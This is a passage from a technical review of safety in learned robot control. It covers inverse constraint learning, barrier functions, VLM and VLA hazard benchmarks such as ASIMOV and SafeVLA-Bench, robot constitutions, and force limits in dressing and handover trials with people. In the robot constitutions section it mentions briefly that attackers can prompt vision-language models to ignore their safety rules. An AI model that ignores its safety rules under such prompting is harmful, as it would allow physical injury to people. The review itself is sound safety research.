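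2. Compare it with the expert, who never enters the tube but has some chance of visiting every state outside it.
3. Train a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's.

The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in s. If the learner spends 2% of its time in some state and the expert 1%, the score is 0.7. If the expert spends only 0.01% there, it is 5.3. If the expert never goes there, the score is infinite. The states with infinite scores are therefore exactly those in the tube, and nothing in the scores separates the failure set from the rest of it.

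The weakest assumption is that the expert visits every safe state, which Qadri and colleagues concede is hard to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations of several tasks help, because only the combined recordings have to cover the safe states. But any safe state missing from all of them also gets an infinite score, so a real program marks both the tube and the safe states that no recording covers.

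The expert must also be reliably safe, and not just lucky, because even a narrow escape puts states from the tube into the recordings.

### A brisk car and a sluggish one

Many earlier experiments could not have revealed the difference because, as Qadri and colleagues point out, researchers commonly used agile systems. If a robot can stop or turn away almost at once, its tube is hardly larger than the failure set.

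They therefore simulated two versions of a car. Both roll forward at 0.6 units a second by default. The agile car can change that speed by up to 1.5, so it can reverse at 0.9. The sluggish car can change its speed by only 0.7, so it can barely reverse, and it turns less than half as fast. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 units a second along each axis. If the disturbance pushes them straight towards an obstacle ahead, only the agile car can back away.

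The obstacle was a disc with a radius of 1. Programs given its location produced about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, from which the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues inferred a constraint for each car. For comparison, a standard solver calculated each car's tube on a grid of 8 million states.

Both sets of experts were avoiding the same disc, but the program inferred a different constraint for each car. Each constraint resembled that car's tube, which was larger for the sluggish car. Qadri and colleagues attributed the imperfect match to gaps in the demonstrations. More starts and goals would have helped, but each one required training another policy. The test was small and used a very simple system, and the main support for the result is the proof.

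The choice of accuracy measure can also hide the difference between the tube and the failure set. Zhang and colleagues scored CF-KKT's maze maps only for a robot at rest. A robot at rest needs no distance to stop, so the two are the same in those states. The average overlap of 0.71 therefore does not measure how well the method learned which speeds are safe near a wall.

### Passing the rule to another robot

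Suppose the demonstrations come from an old arm that can slow down at only 0.5 m/s². It needs 1 metre to stop from 1 m/s, while the brisk kitchen arm, which can slow down at 2 m/s², needs 0.25 metres. For an arm moving at v metres a second, the inferred rule requires a distance of v² metres, though v²/4 would be enough for the brisk arm. At any given distance, the rule therefore limits the brisk arm to half the speed it could safely use. Half a metre from the cook, the limit is 0.71 m/s instead of 1.41 m/s. Qadri and colleagues also note that some robots may find no policy that satisfies a constraint inferred from another robot's demonstrations.

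The opposite transfer, giving the old arm the brisk arm's rule, can injure someone. If a filter only checks whether the arm currently satisfies the rule, the old arm can approach a person at 1 metre a second until it is 25 centimetres away. It then brakes as hard as it can and still hits the person at 0.87 metres a second. The general reason, given in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), is that a robot can satisfy a constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later.

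A planner that re-optimises under the rule behaves differently because it uses a model of the old arm's brakes and requires the rule to hold at every future moment. At 1 metre a second, it starts braking 1 metre away, because braking any later would violate the rule before the arm stopped. It must plan at least 2 seconds ahead to predict this violation.

Planning with a constraint inferred from a moderately agile robot can't make a sluggish robot too cautious if the sluggish robot's tube contains the agile one's. Qadri and colleagues assume this containment, yet they expect the sluggish robot to be too cautious. A sluggish robot that starts outside its own tube can stay outside it for good, which also keeps it outside the smaller tube. The borrowed constraint therefore rules out nothing the robot could safely do. Extra caution can arise if neither tube contains the other, for example if the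 demonstrator brakes well but turns badly and the robot does the reverse.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned constraint still transfers better to new settings than a learned penalty. As at the simulated road junction, a penalty large enough in one setting may be too small in another, whereas a hard constraint forbids the dangerous route in both. In four small grid worlds, learned penalties led to unsafe policies after the rewards and dynamics changed, while violations under learned constraints fell to zero.

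Their safety guarantee, however, covers only behaviour that violates the constraint in both the old setting and the new one. It does not cover states that are safe for the old arm but dangerous for the new robot, such as moving at 1 metre a second half a metre from the cook.

### When the demonstrator is a person

A person's body differs from a robot arm far more than one arm differs from another. Suppose someone can stop a hand moving at 1 metre a second within 5 centimetres. A constraint inferred from their movements would allow the brisk arm to come equally close at that speed. A filter that checked only this constraint would let the arm hit the cook at 0.89 metres a second. The inferred constraint can also be too strict. Someone whose hands shake carries a full bowl of soup slowly, and a constraint inferred from their movements would make a robot with a steady grip move more slowly than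 it needs to.

Inferred constraints can also reflect a demonstrator's health. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* proposes using this in medicine to infer, from the full-body movements of people with low-back pain, which joints limit them. The experiments used simulated pendulums, one of which resembles a model of how patients stand. In a kitchen, though, if the demonstrator has a stiff shoulder and never reaches for the top shelf, the program may wrongly infer that the shelf is off limits.

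When a person demonstrates a task by steering the robot itself, the difference between their bodies no longer matters, but the controls limit what the person can demonstrate. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a joystick that moves an arm only within a plane, although the arm can also leave it. A constraint learner could easily infer that there is a hazard above the table when the joystick simply couldn't move the arm there. Li and colleagues avoid copying such limits by inferring a reward that depends only on the state reached, which lets the robot find faster movements than those demonstrated.

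Even people who watch or steer the actual robot have to guess how well it can brake and turn. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) accounted for this guess seven years before the theorem. They assume that a supervisor steps in when a robot leaves the states the supervisor believes are safe, and that this belief rests on a possibly mistaken model of the robot. Their program calculates safe sets for vehicles with various maximum turning rates and picks the one that best fits where the supervisor stepped in, and the robots then stay within that set. In a user study, people made significantly fewer unnecessary interventions than with a standard safety controller.

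The method assumes that supervisors never overestimate a robot's agility. Someone new to robots might well overestimate it, and a boundary learned from their interventions would then be too close to the danger. A boundary learned from a timid supervisor makes the robot take longer, but it may suit a household better than the true boundary, because people who expect a collision can be frightened even if the robot would have stopped.

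*SafeMimic* (2025) avoids the problem by learning the task and how to do it safely from different sources. It extracts the steps of a household task from a video of a person, but it checks the robot's actions with safety estimates trained in simulation, so those estimates can fit the robot's own body.

### Separating the danger from the body

Qadri and colleagues propose one remedy for future work, which is to collect demonstrations under several different dynamics, infer a constraint from each set, and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. Hitting the cook is a failure whichever arm does it, so the combined constraint keeps the failure set but drops some of the stopping distance.

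In the braking example, arms that slow down at 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² need 1, 0.5 and 0.25 metres to stop from 1 m/s. The last 25 centimetres are the only stretch that all three constraints forbid, so the combined constraint is the same as that of the arm with the best brakes. If the arms had different strengths, for example if one braked better and another turned better, the combined constraint would forbid less than any single arm's.

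Combining constraints this way also accumulates missed failures, which are more dangerous than false alarms. If each of three constraints misses a different 5% of the failure set, the combined constraint misses 15%. But it removes false alarms in safe places that some demonstrators visited and others did not.

Even with the true failure set, a robot would still have to calculate its own tube. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) aims to make this step fast. While the robot is in use, a single network takes a list of circular obstacles and estimates which states are safe for that robot, without retraining. The method is designed so that any errors are on the cautious side, and it requires the robot's dynamics to be known.

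Another remedy is to describe the constraint without the dynamics. A program that can infer any boundary over positions and speeds will include the stopping distance in the constraint. If the program can only choose a minimum distance between two objects, that distance cannot depend on speed, and the planner has to compute when to brake.

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach with video. Its program tracks a few points on each object in three dimensions. The only constraints it considers are a minimum distance between a point and an object's centre, and a limit on how far a line between two points may tilt from an axis. A separate network learns how the points move in response to commands. The program then looks for the thresholds that best explain why the demonstrated movements were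 close to optimal, and plans with extra margins for its prediction errors. It divided one demonstration, in which a person turned a hammer and inserted it, into three stages with different constraints.

The separation is incomplete. Qiu and colleagues derive a bound on the error in the learned thresholds, and it grows with errors in both the learned dynamics and tracking. The restricted vocabulary also limits which constraints can be expressed. For example, a rule about distances and angles cannot require the arm to move more slowly while it holds a knife.

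Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that fixing the form of the constraint helps. In one set of tests, they specified that the hidden constraint was a limit on position, and their program learned the dynamics separately and inferred the limit from a single demonstration. For a simulated cheetah with a limit at −3.0, it estimated −2.98. For an ant with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, which is too cautious by almost a full unit. ICSDICE, given the same form of constraint and additional recordings, estimated −1.23 for the cheetah and −3.99 for the ant, which would let the ant go almost a full unit too far.

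A cost function can also transfer between very different robots if it is learned without information about the robot's body. Chirra and colleagues learned one from feedback on a simulated point robot, leaving out all information about the robot itself, and used it to train a four-legged robot to reach goals. The four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3, within the limit of 40, compared with 40.9 for a robot trained on the true cost function. Its return was lower, at 1.20 against 1.45. The theorem does not apply here because they learned the cost function from an evaluator's labels, not from what an expert avoided.

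### From an inferred constraint to a barrier function

Recovering the tube is an advantage for a robot with the same dynamics as the demonstrator, because the states outside the tube are the largest set in which the robot can remain safe. Designers of safety filters want this set but usually find it hard to calculate. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on the theorem to obtain such a filter without anyone specifying the failure set.

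The method needs safe demonstrations from an expert, a model of the dynamics, and a reference controller that does the task but does not account for safety. It simulates the reference controller with the current safety filter in place and trains a network to distinguish the resulting states from the expert's. That network then labels states from new simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and a second network learns a control barrier function from the labels. The cycle repeats until the filtered controller behaves much like the expert. To save time, most experiments trained the barrier function only in the last round.

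The table gives the success and collision rates in simulation. The first method, ROCBF, treats the edge of the region the experts visited as the safety boundary. The last column shows the results the same training data would have produced with correct labels.

| System | ROCBF | Inferred constraint | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 9.8%, 0% | 80.6%, 0% | 86.2%, 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 95.0%, 5.0% | 99.8%, 0.2% | 99.4%, 0.6% |
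| Car | 6.4%, 69.3% | 97.6%, 1.8% | 99.6%, 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 0%, 75.0% | 77.2%, 17.1% | 98.0%, 1.5% |

On the first three systems, the inferred labels were nearly as good as the correct ones. The quadrotor, which had the most variables and only 60 demonstrations, hit the ground in 17.1% of runs. Retraining the barrier in every round took about a quarter longer and reduced this to 9.3%, which is still six times the rate with correct labels.

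The coverage assumption also led the program to mark the open space further from the obstacle as unsafe, because the point robot's experts had stayed fairly near the obstacle. Yang and Sibai add that the results depend heavily on the score above which a state counts as unsafe. They set this score separately for each system, between 0.3 and 0.6.

In all four tests, the demonstrators were programs, and they controlled the same simulated system that the filter later protected. A household robot that learned from its owner would have neither advantage.

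## Constraints taken from language and vision models (from 2024)

Inferring a constraint from behaviour takes many careful demonstrations. But people have written down much of what they know about harm in recipes, safety leaflets and accident reports. A model trained on such text can classify a knife left blade-up in an open dishwasher as dangerous without a demonstration.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term *semantic safety* for the many common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or point a knife at someone. They recall roboticists saying in 2009 that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws could not be built into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images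 and text as input and outputs text, can now apply rules written in English.

Text from a language or vision model does not directly control a robot, so researchers have used these models to name hazards for a safety filter, score behaviour during training, and check a robot's plans against written rules.

### Naming hazards for a filter

Lukas Brunke and colleagues took the first approach in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024). Their system gets from a camera image to a movement in four steps:

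1. Software builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from camera images and labels the objects in it.
2. A large language model infers which positions, movements and poses would be unsafe in that scene.
3. The system turns each answer into a geometric constraint.
4. A control barrier function corrects any command that would violate a constraint.

Suppose the robot is carrying a cup of water and the model outputs the rule that water must not pass above a laptop. The forbidden region is then the column of air above the laptop. The filter slows the cup as it nears this column, and can limit the cup's tilt in the same way.

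This also lets a robot treat a knife differently from a spoon, which a cost function based only on distance and speed cannot do. If h is the distance from the cook's hand in metres, the speed limit could be 2h metres a second for a spoon and 0.5h for a knife. At 20 centimetres, the spoon could approach at up to 0.4 metres a second and the knife at up to 0.1.

The language model can be slow because the filter does not need a new answer at every step. It could check all 4,950 pairs among a hundred kinds of object overnight. But a list of dangerous pairs would leave out hazards that involve a third object, such as a lamp cord caught on a pitcher.

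Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm in a kitchen, with either a person steering it remotely or a learned policy controlling it. People took part as operators, and the tests did not measure whether the filter prevents injuries. The filter's guarantee covers only hazards that the language model names and objects that the map contains, so perception errors can still cause collisions, as they did with AEGIS.

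### Scoring behaviour during training

A VLM can also supply a safety signal during training without being used when the robot is deployed. In ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi use an 8-billion-parameter VLM to rate camera images from 0 to 1 on several questions. The standard questions for navigation are how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards an obstacle, whether it is touching one, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. Their weights are 5, 4, 5, 2 and 3, so the weighted sum, ρ, runs from 0 to 19.

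These sums mean little by themselves. Each training run therefore also has a label that records whether anything unsafe happened. A simple statistical model uses the labels to choose two numbers, a and b, which turn the sum into a safety margin:

ℓ = −(aρ + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = −4, an image with a sum of 6 has a margin of 1 (safe), and one with a sum of 10 has a margin of −1 (unsafe). This margin replaces the hand-written one in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A second network, the *safety critic*, learns from the margins whether the robot can still avoid a violation after a given action.

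If the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training ignores the reward and pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates as safer. The finished policy turns images into movements without the VLM or a filter.

The table compares ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, which uses a Lagrangian multiplier. A run counts as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation.

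| Simulated task | SafeVLA: success, cost | ShieldVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a simple car | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Drive a small robot indoors | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Navigate a home | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
| Fetch an object | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Reach past a cylinder | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduces safety cost by 57% on average. Based on the costs in the table, however, the reductions for the five policies average about 47%, and the total cost falls by 55%. That is still a large improvement, but three of the policies failed or broke a rule in more than half of their runs.

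The VLM's contribution to safety is less clear. Tayal and Nambi replaced its scores with a signal that recorded only whether the robot had collided, and left everything else unchanged. On two of the four tasks they tried, this reduced the cost further, from 6.90 to 2.80 for the small robot and from 3.50 to 1.20 for the arm reaching past a cylinder, but success also fell, from 54% to 31% and from 45% to 25%. On these two tasks, the VLM's scores mainly helped the robot complete the task, because they showed how far it was from a collision. On the two household tasks, the scores did reduce the cost.

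The standard questions also make little use of a VLM's ability to judge harm. They concern obstacles in general, so a knife and a spoon in the same place should get similar scores. For the household tasks, Tayal and Nambi based the questions on SafeVLA's five hand-written rules. A larger VLM can propose extra questions when an unsafe image scores better than a safe one, but it still needs the labels to find such mistakes. All the tests were in simulation, with no real or simulated people.

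### Do the scores give any warning?

Tetteh and Fleming examined whether a model's scores rise before a collision. They used CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a caption. In training, a match with captions of safe driving increased the reward. They also measured the match with dangerous captions, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and used its average over each round of 20,000 steps in updating the Lagrangian multiplier.

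In the densest simulated traffic, the share of drives that exceeded four times the cost limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the lightest traffic it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. There was no detectable change in medium traffic or in a separate task where a car had to reach a goal.

Even the improvement in dense traffic may have come partly from cars doing less. With CLIP, 28.6% of drives had no safety cost but also earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. The danger scores can't explain the improvement, since they had almost no effect on the multiplier. In the simulated car race, they tightened the cost limit of 25 by only about 0.001. Averaging the scores over 20,000 steps also discards the order of events, so the average could not be used to predict a particular collision even if every score were perfect.

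Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether individual danger scores in the car race gave warning of a collision. They compared the scores of images from the 1 to 40 steps before a collision with those of other images. The image from before the collision scored higher in only 20% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the policy, the time window and how the scores were scaled, whereas guessing would give 50%.

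This is strong evidence against using CLIP as an early warning in that race, but weaker evidence against ShieldVLA, which uses a newer model, more specific questions and a separate score for each image. Tetteh and Fleming did not test for early warning in the traffic simulator, where safety had improved. All their experiments used simulated vehicles, without people.

### Robot constitutions

Written rules can also guide a robot directly. Sermanet and colleagues call a set of such rules a *robot constitution*. The VLM takes the rules, a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction as input, and outputs whether the instruction breaks a rule. If the instruction breaks no rule, a separate controller can carry it out. Otherwise, the robot can refuse, and the VLM can cite the rule and suggest an alternative. In one example, a robot cook is told to leave the kitchen with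 the stove on, and the VLM outputs that the robot should turn off the stove first.

Sermanet and colleagues generated many of their rules automatically. A VLM looked at ordinary pictures of homes and offices and suggested a change that would make each scene more hazardous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The VLM then wrote several possible situations for the scene, good and bad instructions for each situation, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The situation matters because picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dinner table.

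Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions by comparing the VLM's verdicts with people's judgements of which instructions were undesirable. The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement, more than human-written constitutions or no constitution. Automatic revision, which tends to make the rules more general, raised one constitution's agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. They do not recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ. A household can read and change its robot's rules, which it could not do with the weights of a neural network.

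However, a VLM can misapply even a well-worded rule. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that VLMs can make false statements and that attackers can prompt them to ignore their rules. A long, detailed constitution is more robust to tampering with the model than a short one, which relies more on the underlying model's good behaviour.

### From hospital reports to test questions

The agreement figures come from ASIMOV, a benchmark that Sermanet and colleagues built partly from hospital injury reports. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. This version draws on a US system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from the emergency departments of roughly 100 hospitals.

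One report describes a three-year-old diagnosed with poisoning who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A language model turns such a report into a short scenario and adds an action a robot might take, in this case telling the grandmother. A second model can criticise the draft so that the first can improve it. Five people then judge which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, how the action changes the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action. The researchers discarded scenarios on which people disagreed too much, leaving 319.

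In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with best scores of 74% for how an action would change the risk and 66% for the severity afterwards. Always answering that the action makes no difference to the risk would have scored 38% (121 of 319 scenarios).

Models also scored lower when shown video instead of text. On 287 AI-generated videos of developing accidents, GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower than on text and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell less. Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the one people gave.

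A third test measured whether models respect a robot's physical limits. For example, given an instruction that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms, the model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the stated limit. Giving models more time to reason reduced the errors, and so did training them on just 200 examples.

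All three of those leading models now have successors, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But even a much better score would not show that a model is suitable for vetoing a robot's actions. Suppose 10 of a robot's next 10,000 plans are dangerous, and a model judges both dangerous and harmless plans correctly 90% of the time. It would stop 9 dangerous plans and 999 harmless ones. Dangerous situations are far more common in benchmarks built from injury reports than in an ordinary day in a kitchen, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often a robot would stop unnecessarily. ASIMOV represents people in text and generated images, and nobody was near a moving robot in these tests.

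In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that plans a task and passes each step to a VLA or another controller. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. It also stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. This is more relevant than a written test because the robot acted on the model's answer, but Hansen and Xu do not report the number of trials or how often the robot failed to stop.

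The accompanying benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, also tests actions. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it measures whether a model refuses tasks that break the robot's operating limits, triggers a protective stop when someone is too close, withholds tasks that the VLA cannot do, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls stopping for people a key requirement of collaborative safety standards.

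Google DeepMind does not treat the model as a safety device, though. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, also from the company, says that the models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### When the model moves the arm

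Vision-language-action models (VLAs) offer another test of whether knowledge from text and images leads to safe movement. Many start as vision-language models (VLMs) and then learn to control a robot. If the VLM's knowledge of danger carried over automatically, the robot should handle hazards well without much extra training.

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight VLAs in simulation. They first trained each model on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The robot then had to grasp objects by a safe part, interact with a human stand-in, or move around a hand holding an object. Any violation ended the run and counted as a failure. The table gives the success rates of four models at the easiest and hardest levels. The hardest level was absent from training and included objects at unfamiliar angles, reworded instructions, and unfamiliar objects and hand postures.

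| Model | Safe grasp | Interact with a person | Avoid a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 6%, 4% | 4%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50%, 1% | 68%, 69% | 61%, 43% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 65%, 19% | 75%, 73% | 51%, 50% |
| π0.5 | 79%, 35% | 85%, 83% | 55%, 51% |

The drop in safe grasping matters especially for knives. A model may name the handle as the safe part and still fail to grasp it when the knife lies at an unfamiliar angle.

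A run counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task safely, so Cui and colleagues measured collisions separately. On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%. Most of the remaining runs probably failed without harming anyone, since the models often hesitated, moved back and forth until time ran out, or went for the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided.

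Training on more varied demonstrations, 500 per task instead of 50, reduced π0.5's collision rate on these tasks from 12.7% to 10.0%. When the researchers removed the obstacles from a tabletop task, π0.5 took a direct path to its target, which suggests it had learned to respond to obstacles and had not just memorised detours.

Cui and colleagues tested two other models built for reasoning about robots by giving them a picture and an unsafe instruction. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, but only 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtler trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% of the same three types. These figures count only refusals of unsafe instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

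### Successful but unsafe

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured success and safety separately on existing simulated tasks. They tested 24 policies on tabletop and kitchen tasks, using eight safety rules. For example, a run counted as unsafe if a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, if the robot moved an unrelated object by more than 5 millimetres, or if it tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Each rule applied only where it made sense, so there was no tilt limit when the robot had to put a bottle in a wine rack.

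Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of the tabletop runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest kitchen success rate, 81.9%, but only 50.1% of its runs were safe. GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 succeeded in 43.1% of its kitchen runs and was safe in 52.0%.

Some of these violations, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres aside, would be harmless in a home. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may be a problem with the task or the rule, not with any one policy. Moderate changes to the limits left the rankings fairly stable.

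The simulated scenes contained no people, and the limits do not show what would be safe for a person. A contact of 190 newtons passes the test, although ISO/TS 15066 allows only 140 newtons of sustained force on the chest. Fan and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a real arm. Judging from video, they found that four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

The same measurements can improve a policy. Fan and colleagues paired successful runs that started from the same position but differed in safety, then trained π0.5 to prefer the safer run in each pair. On one group of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The safety labels came from rules applied to the simulator's measurements, not from a language model.

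### Why a right answer may not prevent an injury

A VLM's warning can be correct but come too late. The separation formula in ISO/TS 15066 requires 1.09 metres between the kitchen arm and an approaching person if the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react. If the arm instead waits one second for a VLM's answer, the required distance grows to 3.43 metres, and few kitchens have that much room.

Smaller models answer faster but are often less accurate. GPT-5-mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at recognising injuries in the ASIMOV-2.0 scenarios. More reasoning reduces errors but normally takes longer, although the training on 200 examples both reduced errors and halved the length of the model's reasoning. Hansen and Xu emphasise speed because of this trade-off. When ER 2 had to locate an important event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. Coffee can overflow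 in less time than that, although the figure measures the error in locating the event, not reaction time.

An engineer can avoid some of the delay by having the VLM identify hazards in advance and a fast filter enforce the constraints. This works well for a laptop on the counter but not for a child who runs in later, for the same reason that filters with a fixed obstacle position failed when the obstacle moved.

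The written questions also remove much of the difficulty of noticing a hazard. The ASIMOV scenario describes the child with a pill in his mouth, whereas a robot would have to spot a small white object in a moving hand, perhaps from behind. The lower scores on video are consistent with this difficulty, but even a video question alerts the model that there may be a hazard.

Several newer benchmarks are closer to the conditions a robot faces. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that yes-or-no judgements do not adequately test whether models understand hazards, and their benchmark includes 540 tasks that unfold over time. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests household hazards in a closed loop, where the model's actions affect what happens next, and *RT-Safe* (2026) tests safety in real time.

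Force is harder still because a camera does not measure it. A picture of a gripper on someone's wrist looks much the same at 20 newtons as at 200. In SafeVLA-Bench runs that broke a force limit, the force typically stayed above the limit for one control step on the tabletop and four in the kitchen, which is at most 0.2 seconds. There was little gradual build-up beforehand. A VLM that examines one image a second would miss most of these spikes.

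A speed limit that applies before contact avoids this problem, and a VLM could help set it by recognising when the arm is carrying something heavy.

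## Tests with people and injuries in use (to late 2026)

Most researchers in this field test their policies on objects or simulated people. A few have let a robot running a learned policy touch real people, usually for tasks that require contact, such as dressing someone or taking something out of their hand. The researchers can't forbid all contact in these tasks, so they have to decide how much force is acceptable.

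In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe several complementary notions of safety. They suggest that a practical definition would limit the size of a force, how fast it rises and the total impulse, with different limits for different regions and phases of the task. Most of the studies with people use a single number instead.

### Taking a screw from someone's palm

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a small industrial arm to pick up objects such as screws from a person's open palm. Training took place in simulation, with a flat half-kilogram plate as the hand. The team set the limit for safe contact at 50 newtons, a figure from earlier research on contact between robots and people, and built it into the reward. Leaving aside two terms for smoothness and step size, a contact with force F earns

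500 + 2(50 − F)

The same formula applies above and below the 50-newton limit, so the 51st newton lowers the reward by no more than the 49th does, and a blow of 100 newtons still earns 400 points. The reward encourages gentle contact, but the limit is not a constraint in the sense of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

Even so, the reward worked well in simulation. The arm completed the task in 87% of runs and exceeded 50 newtons in 0.2%, compared with 52% when the reward covered only reaching the hand. With a Lagrangian method, the arm exceeded 50 newtons equally rarely but completed the task in only 56% of runs.

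Before the tests with people, the team added a safety filter that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.3 joules. Twelve healthy volunteers then held out five objects in two positions, three times each, for 360 handovers. The force sensor in the robot's wrist always measured less than 10 newtons, and less than 7 in 95% of handovers.

These touches were gentle, but the filter does not guarantee that contact will be. Mulkana and colleagues argue that limiting the energy also keeps the force below 50 newtons. In the spring model of ISO/TS 15066, this holds only if the tissue is no stiffer than about 4 newtons per millimetre. At 75 newtons per millimetre, the value used earlier for the back of the hand, 0.3 joules would produce a peak force of about 212 newtons on a hand that could not move. The filter allows speeds of up to 0.8 metres a second, but the arm was presumably moving much more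 slowly when it touched the volunteers.

The team had also told the volunteers to be cautious, and some helped by making small adjustments so that the gripper could pick up the object. In separate reaching tests, the arm ended within a centimetre of its target only half the time. The paper describes no emergency stop. It also does not explain why its statistical tests have the degrees of freedom for eight participants instead of 12.

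### Putting on a sleeve

Dressing involves longer contact, and much of the force reaches the person through cloth. A sleeve caught on an elbow can pull hard on the arm even when the gripper is far from the skin, so keeping a minimum distance between them offers little protection.

*One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023) describes a policy that learned in simulation and had no force sensor. It pulled a sleeve over a mannequin's shoulder in all 50 attempts. The success rate fell to 57% in 425 attempts with 17 people aged 19 to 29, who held their arms in five poses. The researchers suspect that some arms differed too much from those in training and that people moved without noticing. Real sleeves also stretched less than simulated ones and caught more easily. Volunteers could ask to stop, but the conditions for ending a trial did not include a force limit.

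Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, added a force limit of 5.4 newtons to this policy. At each step, their program generates many possible movements, predicts the force each would cause and discards those above the limit. It then picks the remaining movement that the original policy rates highest. If every movement exceeds the limit, which happened in about 4% of steps, it picks the one with the lowest predicted force. The team based the limit on forces in earlier successful trials and thought it would be comfortable.

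Simulators cannot accurately reproduce the force of cloth on a body, so the program had to learn its predictions from real people. The team recorded 264 dressing trials with 11 volunteers, and the robot made occasional random movements in some of them. Training on people was acceptable because the forces were low and the robot was slow, but it would be much harder to justify for a robot holding a knife.

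Ten new volunteers took part in 240 trials, 80 of which used the force limit. The robot stopped if the volunteer asked or if the measured force exceeded 15 newtons. With the force limit, it covered 81% of the arm on average, compared with 71% for the two other methods, because avoiding high forces also kept the sleeve from catching.

The measured force still exceeded the 5.4-newton limit at times. Averaged over all time steps, the excess was 0.089 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the other methods. This average can hide a brief peak. One step at 14.3 newtons and 99 steps within the limit would give the same figure.

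Sun and colleagues also compared their method with constrained reinforcement learning in simulation. A Lagrangian method dressed 52% of the arm, while theirs dressed 74%. The Lagrangian method also exceeded the force limit by more on average and needed 8,278 practice runs in the new setting, while theirs needed 225. These results are a strong practical argument for combining a policy trained in simulation with a separate force model when every additional run involves a person.

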